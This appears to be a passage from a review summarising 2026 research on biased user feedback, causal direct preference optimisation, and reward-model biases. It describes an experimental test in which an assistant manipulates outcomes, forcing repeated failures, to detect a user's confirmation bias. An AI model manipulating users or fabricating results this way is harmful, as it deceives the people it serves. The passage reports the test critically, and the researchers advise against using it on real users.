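*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies distorted rewards in the interaction between a user and an assistant. It models the user as a Thompson sampler who tries several options and learns from the results, but sometimes misperceives a result. The assistant sees only the user's choices.

In the simplest version, the user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to succeed at the rate

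ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ).

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed at the rates ν. Suppose u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, one of the combinations they tested, and a student has two study methods that work 80% and 20% of the time. The methods seem to the student to work 40% and 70% of the time, so the student will tend to settle on the worse one. An assistant that sees only choices can never distinguish this student from an unbiased one for whom the second method really is better, even though it should advise the first student to switch and the second to carry on.

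The proof follows the two users round by round. They start with the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability. Each then perceives a success with the same probability, ν, and updates their beliefs in the same way. Their choices and perceived results therefore follow the same probabilities, so honest ratings from the student would not help tell the users apart, though an independent measure of the results, such as test scores, could.

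Even when the assistant can't detect the bias, its advice may still be sound. The formula is equivalent to ν = v + (u − v) · μ, so the better option still seems better to the user whenever u is greater than v. The advice can be wrong when u is smaller than v, or when some options are more distorted than others, as with the clips and lectures. The same proof works in that case too.

The researchers simulated six combinations of u and v, with 20,000 sequences of 500 choices for each. A trained classifier identified the biased users 49.5–50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, did equally badly in a separate test.

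In a second version of the model, the user has a confirmation bias. Successes always register, but the user notices a failure with probability at most

C · (1 − m)^p,

where m is the user's current estimate of the option's success rate, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. A confident user overlooks most failures, which makes the user even more confident. The researchers prove that such a user can get stuck on an inferior option forever. In one simulation, four options had success rates of 50%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and users started out favouring the first. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 got stuck on it. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had 17 times as much regret as unbiased ones. Nobody has established whether choices alone can reveal this kind of bias.

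### Forcing failures to expose a bias

Biechy and colleagues show that an assistant can detect a strong confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. Suppose the user's belief about that option is Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.90. Ten failures would change an unbiased user's belief to Beta(9,11), with a mean of 0.45, and the user would probably try something else. If C = 1 and p = 2, a biased user has about a 95% chance of perceiving all ten failures as successes, in which case the belief becomes Beta(19,1), with a mean of 0.95, and the user keeps choosing the same option.

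In simulations with a very strong bias, a test that dictated which option users took and made it fail needed about 16 failures to classify them with 95% accuracy. A gentler version lets users choose and makes the suspect option fail whenever they pick it. It took 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but unbiased users had only 9.6 failures on average because they soon stopped picking that option. With a much weaker bias (C = 4), the gentler test did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds.

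If v = 0, forced failures can't show whether a user has the simpler bias, because a user with that bias never mistakes a failure for a success and so responds as an unbiased user would. If v is greater than 0, the two users' responses differ, but the researchers have not worked out how many forced failures it would take to detect the difference.

The test also assumes that the assistant knows how much evidence the user already has. An unbiased user who has seen 90 successes and 10 failures would still expect the option to work about 78% of the time after 16 forced failures, so staying with it would be reasonable.

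No people took part in these experiments. When Qwen3-4B received the record of forced failures as well as the choices, it classified at most 68% of users correctly. Its confidence scores were more informative, at best ranking a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time. In another test, the model played the user and reported up to 35% of failures as successes when an option had a good track record, a far weaker bias than in the main simulations.

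The researchers do not recommend using the test on real users. Sixteen failures in a row could drive people away, and the researchers think assistants should never fabricate results. They suggest low-stakes studies in which people consent and receive real evidence they can check.

### Preference data for language models

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to remove confounding from such data. They modify direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

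They used two datasets. In one, people were instructed to focus on either helpfulness or avoiding harm, which affected both the prompts they wrote and the answers they preferred. The other contains votes from 18 Reddit communities with different norms. The method adds a label for the instruction or community to each prompt, calculates the training loss under several labels, and averages the results. This is the same kind of adjustment as averaging over returning and new visitors.

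In tests on three small language models, the method gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred more often than the standard method did. Accuracy rose by three to six percentage points on the Reddit data and by one to three on the other dataset. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 comparisons. If so, each figure has a standard error of about three points, and most of the gains could be due to chance. When another language model judged the answers, the method came first in five of six settings and last in the other.

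Le and colleagues assume that there are no unmeasured confounders. Their method corrects only for recorded factors, so a rater's unrecorded expertise or mood could still bias the result. Averaging can also lose useful information, because people focused on helpfulness and people focused on avoiding harm may want different answers to the same dangerous request. If the developer knows which goal applies, it would be better to keep a separate estimate for each goal, as the intent-based rule does for each intent.

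Distorted rewards are a further problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict human preferences favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1%, and traces such biases to the training data. A high percentage alone doesn't prove distortion, since people may like structure. But the study also found that the models were miscalibrated more than half the time on vague answers and on those full of jargon. Developers can measure these features in the text, unlike a rater's hidden reasons for choosing an answer.

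Feedback from everyday use, such as clicks, copies and upvotes, is cheaper than paid comparisons. But Wang, Pan and colleagues note in *CausalRM* that it is noisy, and that people are more likely to give feedback on answers they feel strongly about. Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied and 10% of them leave a rating, while 30% of the 400 dissatisfied users do. The assistant receives 60 positive and 120 negative ratings, so only a third are positive, although 60% of users are satisfied. A developer who knew both response rates could correct the figure, but the log does not show whether the users who left no rating were satisfied.
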